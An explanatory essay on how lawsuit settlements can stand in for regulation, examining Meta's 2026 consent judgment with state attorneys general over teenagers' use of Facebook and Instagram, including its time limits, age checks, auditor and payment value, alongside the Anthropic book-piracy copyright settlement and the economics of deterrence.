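# Settlements in place of regulation: Meta's 2026 deceptive-practices settlement and the AI copyright payouts

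## How a settlement can do the work of a rule

In the summer of 2026 two large US lawsuits against technology companies ended in settlements. On July 20 a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, as Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). On August 26 a judge in Oakland signed an order under which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, will pay up to $17.1 billion and limit how teenagers use both apps. Meta made the deal with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

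Congress has not limited how long teenagers may spend on Instagram or specified whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books. The plaintiffs sued under older, more general laws, and both cases ended in settlements, which resolve legal claims, usually in exchange for money and promises, without a finding of who was right. How far such agreements can substitute for a statute depends on what they require a company to do and whether the payments are large enough to change what other companies do.

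### From complaint to court order

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiff alleges what the defendant did and which law it broke. Many suits end before a verdict. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give two reasons why both sides may prefer to settle: a trial takes time and money, and its outcome is uncertain.

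The Meta case took almost three years. A group of states filed the complaint in October 2023. The two sides then negotiated for more than two years during the litigation, with lawyers and technical experts taking part, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which the states and Meta filed together. The trial opened on August 18, 2026, and the parties signed the settlement a week later.

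A settlement on its own is a contract, so if one side breaks it, the other generally has to bring a new lawsuit over the contract. To avoid this, the parties can ask the judge to enter their terms as a court order, called a consent judgment. The court can then punish a breach as disobedience of its order. The judge reviews the terms without ruling on the original accusations. Under the test in the joint motion, she asks whether the settlement is fair, reasonable and lawful, whether the parties negotiated it honestly, and whether its terms fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. She need not find that a court would have ordered the same terms after a trial, so the settlement can include obligations that no statute mentions, such as a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

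A consent judgment also gives later cases less guidance than a verdict. Meta denies all the allegations, and its agreement creates no standard of care and no precedent in states that did not join, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Polinsky and Shavell count this among the disadvantages of settling in general, because courts develop the law by deciding cases. They add that a defendant who settles can sometimes keep parts of its conduct secret.

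In return for its payment, the defendant gets a release, a clause in which the party being paid gives up its claims. The wording of the release determines which claims the payment settles. In the Meta deal, the states gave up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct in their complaint, but individuals and school districts can continue to sue, and the release doesn't cover criminal liability. Parties can disagree about how far a release extends. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta told New Mexico that a $725 million settlement with Facebook users, over data that had reached the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, would extinguish the state's own lawsuit. New Mexico's lawyers said Meta was wrong and asked the federal court to make sure the settlement did not accidentally release the state's claims.

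A release mostly covers past conduct, but it can also permit future conduct. The attorneys general gave up certain privacy claims over the data Meta needs to detect users under 13. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* points out that Meta's promise to build a detection model depends on that concession. The enforcers' agreement not to sue serves the same purpose as an exception that a legislature would have written into the statute.

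How closely a judge must supervise a settlement depends partly on who sued. A state attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, can sue companies on the public's behalf. The money goes to the state, and residents have no formal say in the terms. The Anthropic case was a class action, a suit that a few people bring for a large group. Three authors were settling the claims of many others who had never hired them, so the judge had to supervise the settlement more closely. Judge William Alsup at first declined to approve it and put questions to the parties, then gave preliminary approval later in September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Preliminarily Approves $1.5B Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2025). Authors then received notice and could file claims or object. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, had to find that the relief was adequate and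 that the settlement treated class members equitably relative to each other. She overruled 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026), and several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). All this took about ten months, whereas the judge in the Meta case signed on the day the parties asked her to.

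### The older laws behind the claims

The states mainly used deceptive-practices law against Meta, meaning state consumer-protection statutes that prohibit unfair or deceptive business conduct. Legislatures wrote these statutes broadly, so an attorney general can use them against a product that nobody had thought of when they were passed. California, for example, relied on its False Advertising Law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). California argued that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use while misleading families about the risks. The states also brought a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute on the data of children under 13, so Congress had legislated on at least that part of the conduct.

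Deceptive-practices statutes often set a penalty for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts them. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta and imposed $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. A company with many millions of teenage users has trouble predicting how high the count could go, which gives it a reason to settle.

Copyright law has its own version in statutory damages. An infringer owes a sum set by law for each work, and the author does not have to prove any loss. The Anthropic settlement covered more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), so even $3,000 a book comes to over $1.4 billion.

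The companies had two defences against these claims, and each shaped what the plaintiffs sued over. One was Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It would usually block a suit over a harmful video, so the states sued over Meta's own conduct, including the design of its apps and its statements about their safety. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta.

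Fair use in copyright law permits some copying without permission, and judges apply it case by case. Before the Anthropic settlement, Judge Alsup had held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The remaining claim was therefore about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

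### When a payment deters

Suppose that a company gains an amount g from some conduct, and that there is a chance p that it will have to pay a sum F for it. If the company cares only about money and treats a risk as equal to its average cost, it will go ahead as long as g is larger than p × F. The payment deters when

p × F > g.

To make the company bear the full harm h that it causes, F must equal h / p, because the expected payment, p × (h / p), is then exactly h. Jeremy Bentham already had this idea, and Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* brought it into modern economics. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, for which the right fine is $4,000.

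If a company gains 100 from conduct that does 150 of harm, again with a one-in-four chance of paying, even a payment equal to the harm costs it only 37.5 in expectation and leaves it 62.5 ahead. The payment has to exceed 400 before the conduct stops being worthwhile, and it has to reach 600 before the company's expected payment equals the harm. The last column below shows the same payments for a company that gains 200.

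| Payment F | Expected cost (p × F) | What remains of a gain of 100 | What remains of a gain of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 162.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 600 | 150 | −50 | 50 |
| 800 | 200 | −100 | 0 |

The chance p covers more than detection. Anyone could see Instagram's like counts, but Meta could doubt whether a state would sue, whether the claim would survive Section 230 and whether a jury would accept it. The relevant p is the company's own estimate when it acts, because by the time payment is certain, the conduct is over. No multiplier is necessary where a company has no real chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that damages beyond the harm ordinarily make sense only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

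Dividing by p can overstate the payment needed for deterrence, because the formula assumes that a company's behavior does not affect its chance of paying. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak. A precaution would cut the damage from a leak from $6 million to $5 million, which is worth $10,000 to society on average. If the firm faces a flat 25% chance of liability, the precaution saves it only $2,500, and damages have to go up fourfold to restore the incentive. But if the precaution also lowers the chance of liability to 20%, the firm saves $5,000, and doubling the damages is enough. So if more careful companies run a lower risk of having to pay, a payment below h / p does not prove that deterrence has failed.

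By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that settlements dilute deterrence unless the state raises its penalties to compensate, because a defendant who chooses to settle presumably expects to be better off than at trial. A fair count of what a company loses also has to include the conduct terms, which are the requirements in a settlement or judgment to do or stop doing something, apart from paying. If a daily limit on teenagers' use costs Meta advertising revenue, the company bears that loss on top of F.

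### Prices and sanctions

The arithmetic does not show whether the law is meant to stop the conduct. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter defined a price as what someone pays for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. A price is close to the "liability rule" that Calabresi and Melamed described in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under that rule, a person may take something that belongs to another by paying a value that a court sets.

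Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that a price should match the victim's loss, whereas damages meant to deter a forbidden act must exceed the injurer's gain. In the table above, 600 is the correct price for a harm of 150. The company that gains 100 stops, but the company that gains 200 pays and continues. If the payment is a price, that is acceptable, because the company's gain is larger than the harm. If the aim is to forbid the conduct, 600 is too little for that company, and the payment has to be above 800.

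Prices suit activities that are sometimes worth the harm they cause. De Geest (2014) mentions pollution and speeding in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*. Cooter offers two reasons for outright prohibition, and both apply directly to the 2026 cases. The first is that a sale establishes the value of goods more cheaply than a court can, so the law does not let a person take someone's golf clubs and pay compensation afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a book that an AI company could have bought. The second is that some losses, such as a parent's loss of a child, have no money equivalent, so the law should aim to prevent them because it cannot compensate for them. The states' claims about teenagers' mental health at least partly involve losses of this kind.

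A company may treat a sanction as a price by multiplying the penalty by the chance of getting caught. According to Living Economics' summary of Cooter's argument, most people obey a reasonable standard anyway, partly because the penalty jumps suddenly when they cross into what is forbidden. Whether this holds for large companies is an empirical question.

A settlement can resemble either a price or a sanction, in Cooter's terms. One that exchanges money for a release, with no conduct terms, looks like a price if the company can repeat the conduct and expect to settle again for a similar sum. A consent judgment that prohibits the conduct is closer to a sanction, but only if the court's punishment for violating it would outweigh what the company would gain.

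### What "substitute for regulation" can mean

People may mean quite different things when they call settlements a substitute for regulation. The most modest claim is that a settlement fills a gap until a law is passed. *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government* (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta deal as the latest sign of states curbing corporate power without federal participation. A stopgap can succeed even if it is temporary and incomplete. Meta's initial time limits run for five years, which would give a legislature time to act.

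The more ambitious claim, that a settlement can replace a statute, faces the difficulty that a contract binds only those who sign it. Meta's agreement tries to get around this in an unusual way, by making part of the payment and the stricter time limits depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that these companies may do so by settlement, under a statute or through verified voluntary adoption, so for this purpose a deal counts as much as a law. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, told them that the result could come close to a national baseline for how platforms treat children. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) cautions that no party to a voluntary settlement gets everything it wanted. Statutes also involve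 compromise, but rivals, parents and teenagers can lobby the legislators who write them, and the defendant has no veto.

Finally, a settlement may achieve what a law could not, because a company can agree to limits that it would fight in court if a legislature imposed them. In November 2025, Google and Meta sued to challenge a California law restricting minors' social media feeds. Nine months later, Meta agreed in its settlement to a daily time limit and an overnight block. But courts have not settled which limits a legislature can impose. On August 5, 2026, three weeks before the Meta deal, a federal judge in a case over another California law ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, states could legislate at least some limits on feeds without Meta's consent.

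## What Meta must change, and who checks it

Massachusetts and other states began investigating Instagram's effect on young people in 2021, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). On October 24, 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California. Florida filed its own federal suit, which the California court later handled with the joint one. Others, including Massachusetts, sued in their own state courts. In all, 42 attorneys general took part, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jackley Joins Lawsuit Against Meta For Harming Youth Mental Health* (2023).

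### What the states alleged

The joint complaint is 217 pages long and quotes many of Meta's internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its order *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024), summarized three kinds of claim in the complaint: deception, unfair design and the collection of children's data.

The deception claims concerned the gap between what Meta told the public and what it knew. In a report on the third quarter of 2021, Meta said only 0.05 to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In an internal survey from the same period, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying on the app in the past seven days. Both figures can be true. If one view in 2,000 shows bullying, and bullying is spread evenly, someone who looks at about 670 posts a week has a 28% chance of seeing it at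 least once. The states objected that Meta published the first figure without the second.

Meta sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer. In their claims about unfair design, the states alleged that Meta built features to keep teenagers on its apps although it knew the features did harm. One example was Project Daisy, a 2020 experiment in hiding like counts. In one version, users could see the counts only on their own posts, and they compared themselves unfavorably with others less often. Meta's researchers pushed to make this change the default for teenagers, but Meta expected it to reduce revenue and dropped it. Another example was filters that imitate plastic surgery. According to the complaint, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, vetoed a permanent ban on them after colleagues warned him about the effect on girls' body image.

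The third group of claims relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. Meta's rules exclude these children, but an internal report estimated that four million of them were on Instagram in the US in 2015, about 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds. A 2018 document included the words "we do very little to keep U13s off our platform".

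Meta disputed the claims and said it had always acted reasonably and lawfully, according to the joint motion that the Oregon Department of Justice published.

### How the case got past Section 230

Meta asked the federal court to dismiss most of the case under Section 230. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked, for each challenged feature, whether Meta could fix the alleged defect without changing how it publishes its users' posts. Meta could not do so for infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the screen, because the remedy would be to publish fewer posts. Section 230 therefore blocked that claim. It did not block the claim about plastic-surgery filters, because that claim does not depend on publishing anything. A girl can be harmed by seeing her own altered face even if she never posts the picture.

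Under this test, the judge threw out the unfair-design claims over infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts, notifications, like counts and recommendation algorithms. She kept the claims over filters, time-limit tools that users could easily dismiss, and a function that lets one person run several accounts. She also let the deception claims and the children's data claim go ahead, along with the argument that Meta should have warned users about known risks of addiction, which applied to every feature. The states could still tell a jury about infinite scroll, but only to argue that Meta had concealed its risks.

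Meta appealed, but the appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction to hear the Section 230 question at that stage, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had supported the states in the appeal. Massachusetts's highest court ruled more favorably for the states on Section 230 in April 2026, allowing the state's case over Instagram's allegedly addictive design to proceed. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it meant that Meta could win on design in one court and still face a trial over it in another.

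The federal trial opened on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first as a test. Bansal and Hendrix report that it was due to last through October. Arturo Béjar, who used to lead child safety work at Meta, testified in the first week. The settlement followed on August 26. It also covers states that had sued elsewhere, but Meta does not have to start paying any of these states until that state has its own consent judgment.

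### Limits on time and features

The conduct terms apply to Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the states that joined the settlement. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement* (2026), a critical analysis by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reproduces much of the agreement's text.

Teenagers get two hours a day on the two apps combined, and the count resets at midnight. Video and audio of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the limit, unless someone has artificially stretched them to that length. The apps pause briefly after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Between midnight and 6 a.m., teenagers can use only the messaging functions. Notifications stay off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between August 15 and June 15. The daily limit and the night block become stricter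 if Meta's main rivals accept comparable obligations.

These are defaults, and a parent can relax them after linking an account to the teenager's. Meetali Jain of the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should make their products safe from the start instead of relying on parents to police their children. EFF objects to the teenager's loss of privacy. The parent sees the usernames of the teenager's connections and of everyone who messages them, and learns about repeated searches for suicide or self-harm. That could endanger a teenager whose home is not safe. EFF adds that Meta has no good way to check whether the adult is the parent, so an older friend might be able to lift the limits.

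The agreement also requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, but official descriptions of this term differ. The California Attorney General describes a ban on showing numbers of likes or reactions to anyone under 18. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Calvert mention only the counts on teenagers' own posts. If the narrower description is right, Meta has not agreed to the version of Project Daisy that its researchers tested, which hid the counts on other people's posts. Those are the counts that invite comparison.

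Within four months, Meta must offer teenagers a non-personalized feed of posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. The setting must be no more than three taps or swipes away. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay. The teenager or a supervising parent has to make both changes, which EPIC regards as the main weakness of the deal. EPIC considers the non-personalized feed the strongest tool against compulsive use, but Meta can leave the personalized feed as the default and keep using behavioral data to work out what keeps people on the app.

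The ban on "cosmetic procedure filters" is stricter, because it doesn't depend on a setting. It covers effects that reshape a face in ways that would otherwise take surgery or extreme makeup. The agreement still allows filters that turn the user into an elf or a puppy, ordinary makeup effects, and obvious parody. The states have to send Meta examples of banned and permitted effects, which an agency would usually provide in guidance on a statute.

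Other terms cover safety more generally. Meta must make teenagers' accounts private by default and stop adults from messaging teenagers they aren't connected with. It must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Finally, the judgment prohibits Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. State law already prohibited deception, but a new false statement would now also violate a court order. However, no court has ruled that the 2021 figures on bullying were misleading, and Meta could argue that a report on harmful content is not a statement about a safety feature.

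EPIC points out that many of the terms overlap with the Teen Accounts and parental controls that Meta already advertised, and Meta has had its own rules on cosmetic filters since 2019. The attorneys general answer that the protections are now enforceable. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, spoke of "real enforceable protections" that would arrive within months. He is right about enforceability, since Meta could previously withdraw a voluntary feature whenever it liked, as it did with Project Daisy before the feature became a default. EPIC also sees value in an enforceable minimum but complains that this one is low.

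It is too early to know how teenagers' use of Meta's platforms will change. PPC Land's date for the first payment implies that the agreement took effect in late August 2026. The protections for teenage accounts are due between late December 2026 and late February 2027, four to six months after the agreement took effect, and the age checks are due by late August 2027.

### Age checks and their error rates

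All these limits depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Until now it has mostly relied on the birth date people enter when they sign up. Under the agreement it must use at least one age-checking method on every user in the participating states, adults included, and sort them into three groups: under 13, 13 to 17, and adult. It can license a commercial method or develop its own.

The agreement caps the share of teenagers whom a method wrongly passes as adults:

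| Method | Deadline | Ages 16–17 | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | One year | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own | One year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 10% | 5% |

With a commercial method that barely meets the standard, 100 out of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 would still get adult accounts. The number could be higher, because the caps don't count teenagers who trick the system. Meta has to deal with them separately, by limiting repeated attempts and monitoring adult accounts for behavior that suggests the user is a teenager.

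The agreement sets no cap on the opposite error, mistaking an adult for a teenager. EFF criticizes this omission, which matters because a company can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose Meta gave adult accounts only to people whose estimated age was at least 21. Fewer 17-year-olds would get through, but many 19-year-olds would end up with a two-hour limit. They could appeal, and Meta would have to decide in a "timely manner" and give its reasons. A new user who has not gone through an age check after 14 days also gets restrictions, though the agreement provides a separate set of protections for people who say they are adults. For old accounts, EFF expects that Meta may use what it already knows, such as that the account itself is more than 18 years old.

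Privacy groups disagree about age checks. EFF believes that checking everyone's age threatens the anonymity of adults and teenagers, and that the settlement should have made Meta collect less data. EPIC accepts age checks if companies delete the data promptly, and welcomes the agreement's security rules and yearly independent testing. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says that users will not have to submit government identification. Meta may keep the data only as long as it needs to determine a person's age, and must then delete it within "a reasonable period of time", which the agreement does not define. It may keep some information about the method used for longer, to detect cheating. These rules limit what Meta can do with the data, but adults must still go through an age check, which is EFF's more basic objection.

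For children under 13, the standard is looser. Meta must build a model to find them and remove their accounts. After the first year, Meta sets a "reasonably achievable" target for the second and explains any shortfall to the auditor, according to ComplexDiscovery. It does the same for the third year. An outside standard was perhaps hard to write, because nobody outside Meta knows how many such children are on its apps, but this arrangement leaves the target to a company that allegedly did very little to keep them off.

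EFF's other major objection concerns speech. Meta promises to keep "age-inappropriate" material away from teenagers, including nudity, self-harm and restricted goods. It has used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rule to posts about breast cancer. The states can now enforce the promise, so EFF fears that an attorney general who dislikes posts about sexuality or reproductive health could threaten Meta with legal action until it hides them. Meta would also have trouble invoking its First Amendment right to free speech against terms it had signed. The agreement offers some protection because it defines inappropriate content using Meta's own Community Standards, so a state would have to argue that Meta had misapplied its own rules. Still, Meta may well prefer hiding a disputed post to arguing about it in court, and the teenagers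 who wanted to read it are not parties to the agreement.

### The auditor

An independent auditor checks whether Meta does what it promised. A committee of up to six attorney general offices from both political parties represents the states. The committee and Meta must agree on the auditor, so each side can reject a candidate it considers too lenient or too hostile.

The auditor can then interview staff, examine Meta's systems, and see raw data, internal documents and messages that are reasonably relevant to the terms. The only exception is material protected by legal privilege, such as confidential legal advice. This is much more access than an outside researcher normally gets, and it lets the states find out what is happening inside the company without starting a lawsuit.

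The auditor reports regularly and can take concerns straight to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. To force a change that Meta refuses to make, the states would have to go back to court. The agreement lets any state do so without delay if that state believes public health or safety requires it.

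The states must treat the audit reports as confidential. Jeff Allen, who leads research at the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the actual data. A public summary would only partly help, since parents could not check its conclusions against the figures. The secrecy is awkward in a case that began with the charge that Meta published reassuring numbers and withheld alarming ones, although six attorneys general's offices will now see both.

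Béjar goes further and wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to show that teenagers experience less harm, as measured by someone other than Meta. Under the agreement, Meta must regularly evaluate how often teenagers see inappropriate content and have harmful experiences, and the auditor gets access to the results. This will provide some of the information he wants, but Meta designs and runs the measurement. The targets that the attorneys general announced concern other things, such as how quickly Meta answers reports, so Meta could meet them while the share of teenagers who witness bullying each week stays at 28%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. For bullying on the same app, a survey of users and a count of views gave figures hundreds of times apart.

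The audits last five years, according to EPIC, but most of the terms last ten. After the audits end, the states will have to detect violations on their own.

### What the agreement leaves out

The settlement lets Meta keep infinite scroll. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that it is one of the design features the settlement does not address, and that Meta had optimized both apps for engagement and profit. Rubinowitz, a critic quoted by Techopedia, said the states "put a meter on the machine" and left the machine as it was. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, replied that the framework gives parents more control and should become the industry standard.

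The 2024 ruling gives some indication of whether the states could have won more at trial, because it determined which designs they could still challenge as unfair in the federal case.

| Feature | Unfair-design claim after the 2024 ruling | What Meta agreed to for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Blocked | Nothing |
| Disappearing posts (Stories) | Blocked | Nothing |
| Autoplay | Blocked | An option to turn it off |
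| Personalized feed | Blocked | An option to switch to a feed in order of time |
| Notifications | Blocked | Off at night and during school hours |
| Like counts | Blocked | Hidden by default |
| Cosmetic filters | Allowed | Banned |
| Weak time-limit tools | Allowed | A two-hour limit that only a parent can lift |
| Multiple accounts | Allowed | A duty to look for duplicate accounts |

The states obtained firm terms where they still had a claim, and options, defaults or nothing where the judge had blocked it. Winning the federal trial probably would not have led to a ban on infinite scroll, at least not on the ground that the design was unfair. This partly answers King and Rubinowitz, although the remaining features are no less of a problem. The agreement also shows what a settlement can add, since Meta accepted limits on notifications and like counts that this court had said the states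 could not pursue as unfair design.

The night block does not apply to messaging, so a teenager can still chat at 2 a.m. Other terms do apply to messaging. Besides the restrictions on unknown adults, Meta must look for message threads with suspicious accounts and notify supervising parents when their child first exchanges messages with an adult.

The conduct terms that the attorneys general announced do not include any for AI chatbots, and the agreement's definitions make chatbots hard to bring in. The obligations apply to a "Meta SMP" (social media platform), and the joint motion identifies Meta's platforms as Facebook and Instagram. A separate Meta chatbot app would be neither. A chatbot inside Instagram is part of a covered app, so the general time limits should apply to it, but the agreement has no rule about what the chatbot may say to a 14-year-old or whether it may act as a companion.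 Another definition, "New SMP Entrant", covers newcomers that could disrupt the part of the deal that depends on rivals. A chatbot might meet its numerical tests (five million teenage users and 30 minutes of daily use over four months), but it would also have to work much like Instagram, YouTube, Snap or TikTok, and a program that only converses with its user does not. King still expects an indirect effect. She thinks the settlement is a warning to AI developers that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat young users.

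### Who can still sue, and when the terms end

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and it can still argue against the next plaintiff that a court could not have imposed these limits. Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, argues that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta has conceded that law enforcers can regulate platform design. But a company can consent to a limit without conceding that a court had the power to impose it.

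Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts fall outside the release and continue. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to stop the losses from these suits and will not succeed. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, keeps its powers because the states' concession on children's data does not bind it.

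Texas, New Mexico and Florida stayed outside the main agreement. Texas made its own deal with Meta, according to JURIST, and New Mexico had already won a court order. If Meta accepts stricter limits in a deal with one of the states, the others get them within 30 days.

Meta says most of the terms last ten years. The initial time limits last only five, so they will expire around the time children who were eight at the settlement turn 13 and can open an account. Alice Peisch, a Massachusetts legislator who welcomed the deal, called the five-year commitment significant and said she would keep working for lasting standards in state law.

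## What Meta pays, and the part that depends on its rivals

On the day of the settlement, officials who had signed the same agreement announced different amounts. The attorney general of the District of Columbia put the guaranteed money at $12.1 billion. Connecticut's put it at $12.19 billion, and California's cited Meta's figure of $12.7 billion, as Gioino reported in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (2026). The states put the most that Meta might pay at $17.1 billion, and Meta put it at $18 billion.

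### What the totals include

The agreement splits Meta's main payment to the states in two. Meta owes the guaranteed payment, about $12.1 billion, whatever other companies do, in ten installments from September 2026 to January 2035. It owes the contingent payment, about $5 billion more, only if its rivals accept similar limits and payments.

The agreement also sets up a $75 million fund for costs. Most of the same attorneys general will divide another $459 million from a settlement, reached at the same time, of older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, according to Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026).

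Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a separate deal on the same day and put it at "over $1 billion", according to the trade publication ESG Dive. Texas has about 31 million residents, so $1 billion comes to roughly $32 each. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, told Gioino that the multistate deal comes to $40 to $50 per resident. Texas therefore did not do better per resident by negotiating alone, unless its total is well above $1 billion.

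| Part | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payment | About $12.1 billion | None |
| Contingent payment | About $5 billion | Rivals accept similar terms |
| Cost fund | $75 million | None |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | $459 million | Separate claims, settled at the same time |
| Texas | Over $1 billion | Separate deal |

Texas explains most of the gap between the two published totals. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts both deals and arrives at about $18 billion. Meta divided its $18 billion into $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion contingent, both larger than the states' figures. That would fit if about 30% of the Texas money also depended on rivals, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic. The Cambridge Analytica money and the cost fund could account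 for the larger guaranteed part, but not for the extra $300 million in the contingent part. Connecticut's $12.19 billion is probably the guaranteed payment plus the cost fund. Everything in the table adds up to a little over $18.6 billion, which is the most Meta could pay.

By Keller's count, the 51 attorneys general in the multistate deal get an average of about $235 million each, or $333 million if the contingent payment comes through. The shares vary greatly. South Dakota announced $53 million, its largest consumer-protection settlement with a single company, according to Hult (2026) in *South Dakota attorney general urges beefed-up consumer protection*. Florida's attorney general, who is still suing Meta, said the others had settled for "peanuts".

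Legislators will decide how to spend much of the money. The California Attorney General says the state's legislature and governor will ultimately decide how to use a significant portion of California's share. In South Dakota, Attorney General Marty Jackley also wants lawmakers to decide, but he has asked them to put at least some of the money toward consumer protection. If they agree, some of the money from this case would help pay for later ones. Elected representatives therefore have a say in how the money is spent, though they had none in setting the time limits. The settlement will also establish an independent foundation for research on social media, according to Meta, as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

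### What the payment costs Meta

A company that pays over more than eight years pays less than the headline figure, because it can invest or use the money in the meantime. To find the cost in today's money, assume ten equal installments of $1.21 billion, one in September 2026 and one each January from 2027 to 2035. Assume also an interest rate of 5% a year, roughly what a large company might pay to borrow. The first installment counts in full. An installment due in t years counts for

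$1.21 billion / 1.05^t.

The January 2027 payment, four months away, is worth $1.19 billion today, while the January 2035 payment, eight years and four months away, is worth $0.81 billion. All ten payments together are worth about $10.1 billion.

A tax deduction may reduce the cost further. US law generally does not let a company deduct what it pays a government over a violation of the law, but it makes an exception for restitution, meaning money that makes up for harm. To use the exception, the company needs a settlement that identifies the sum as restitution, and it must also be able to show that this is true. The agreement's tax clause can help Meta only with the first requirement, so the tax authorities could still refuse the deduction.

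If Meta can deduct half of the guaranteed $10.1 billion at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it saves 10.5% of the payment, and the cost falls to about $9 billion. Meta made a profit of $60.5 billion in 2025, or $166 million a day, so the payment would cost it about 55 days of profit. The table below shows the cost under other assumptions.

| Interest rate | Share deductible | Value today | Cost after tax | Days of 2025 profit |
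|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Half | $10.8 billion | $9.7 billion | 58 |
| 5% | None | $10.1 billion | $10.1 billion | 61 |
| 5% | Half | $10.1 billion | $9.0 billion | 55 |
| 5% | All | $10.1 billion | $8.0 billion | 48 |
| 8% | Half | $9.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 49 |

Under any of these choices, the cost stays between a month and a half and two months of profit. If Meta also had to make the contingent payment, and paid all $17.1 billion on the same schedule with half deductible, the cost would rise to about $12.8 billion, or 77 days of profit. The Texas deal, the cost fund and the Cambridge Analytica money would add about nine days at face value.

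The calculation leaves out the private lawsuits that continue. It also leaves out what Meta loses when teenagers spend less time on its apps, and what it spends on age checks and audits. Nobody outside Meta has the figures to tell whether those costs exceed the payment.

Several commentators compared the payment with Meta's market value instead. Gioino puts that value at $1.46 trillion, which makes the full $17.1 billion about 1% of it, and a technology-law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) likened the deal to a 1% tax. The after-tax cost of the guaranteed payment alone is closer to 0.6% of market value. Jess Nall, a litigator who defends technology companies, told Gioino that the amount sounds splashy but is "not really all that big" compared with Meta's revenue and market value.

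The four states in the first trial sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert. Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion. Dividing the guaranteed payment among the states by population would give those four about $2.5 billion, just over 1% of what they sought, though the actual split does not follow population exactly.

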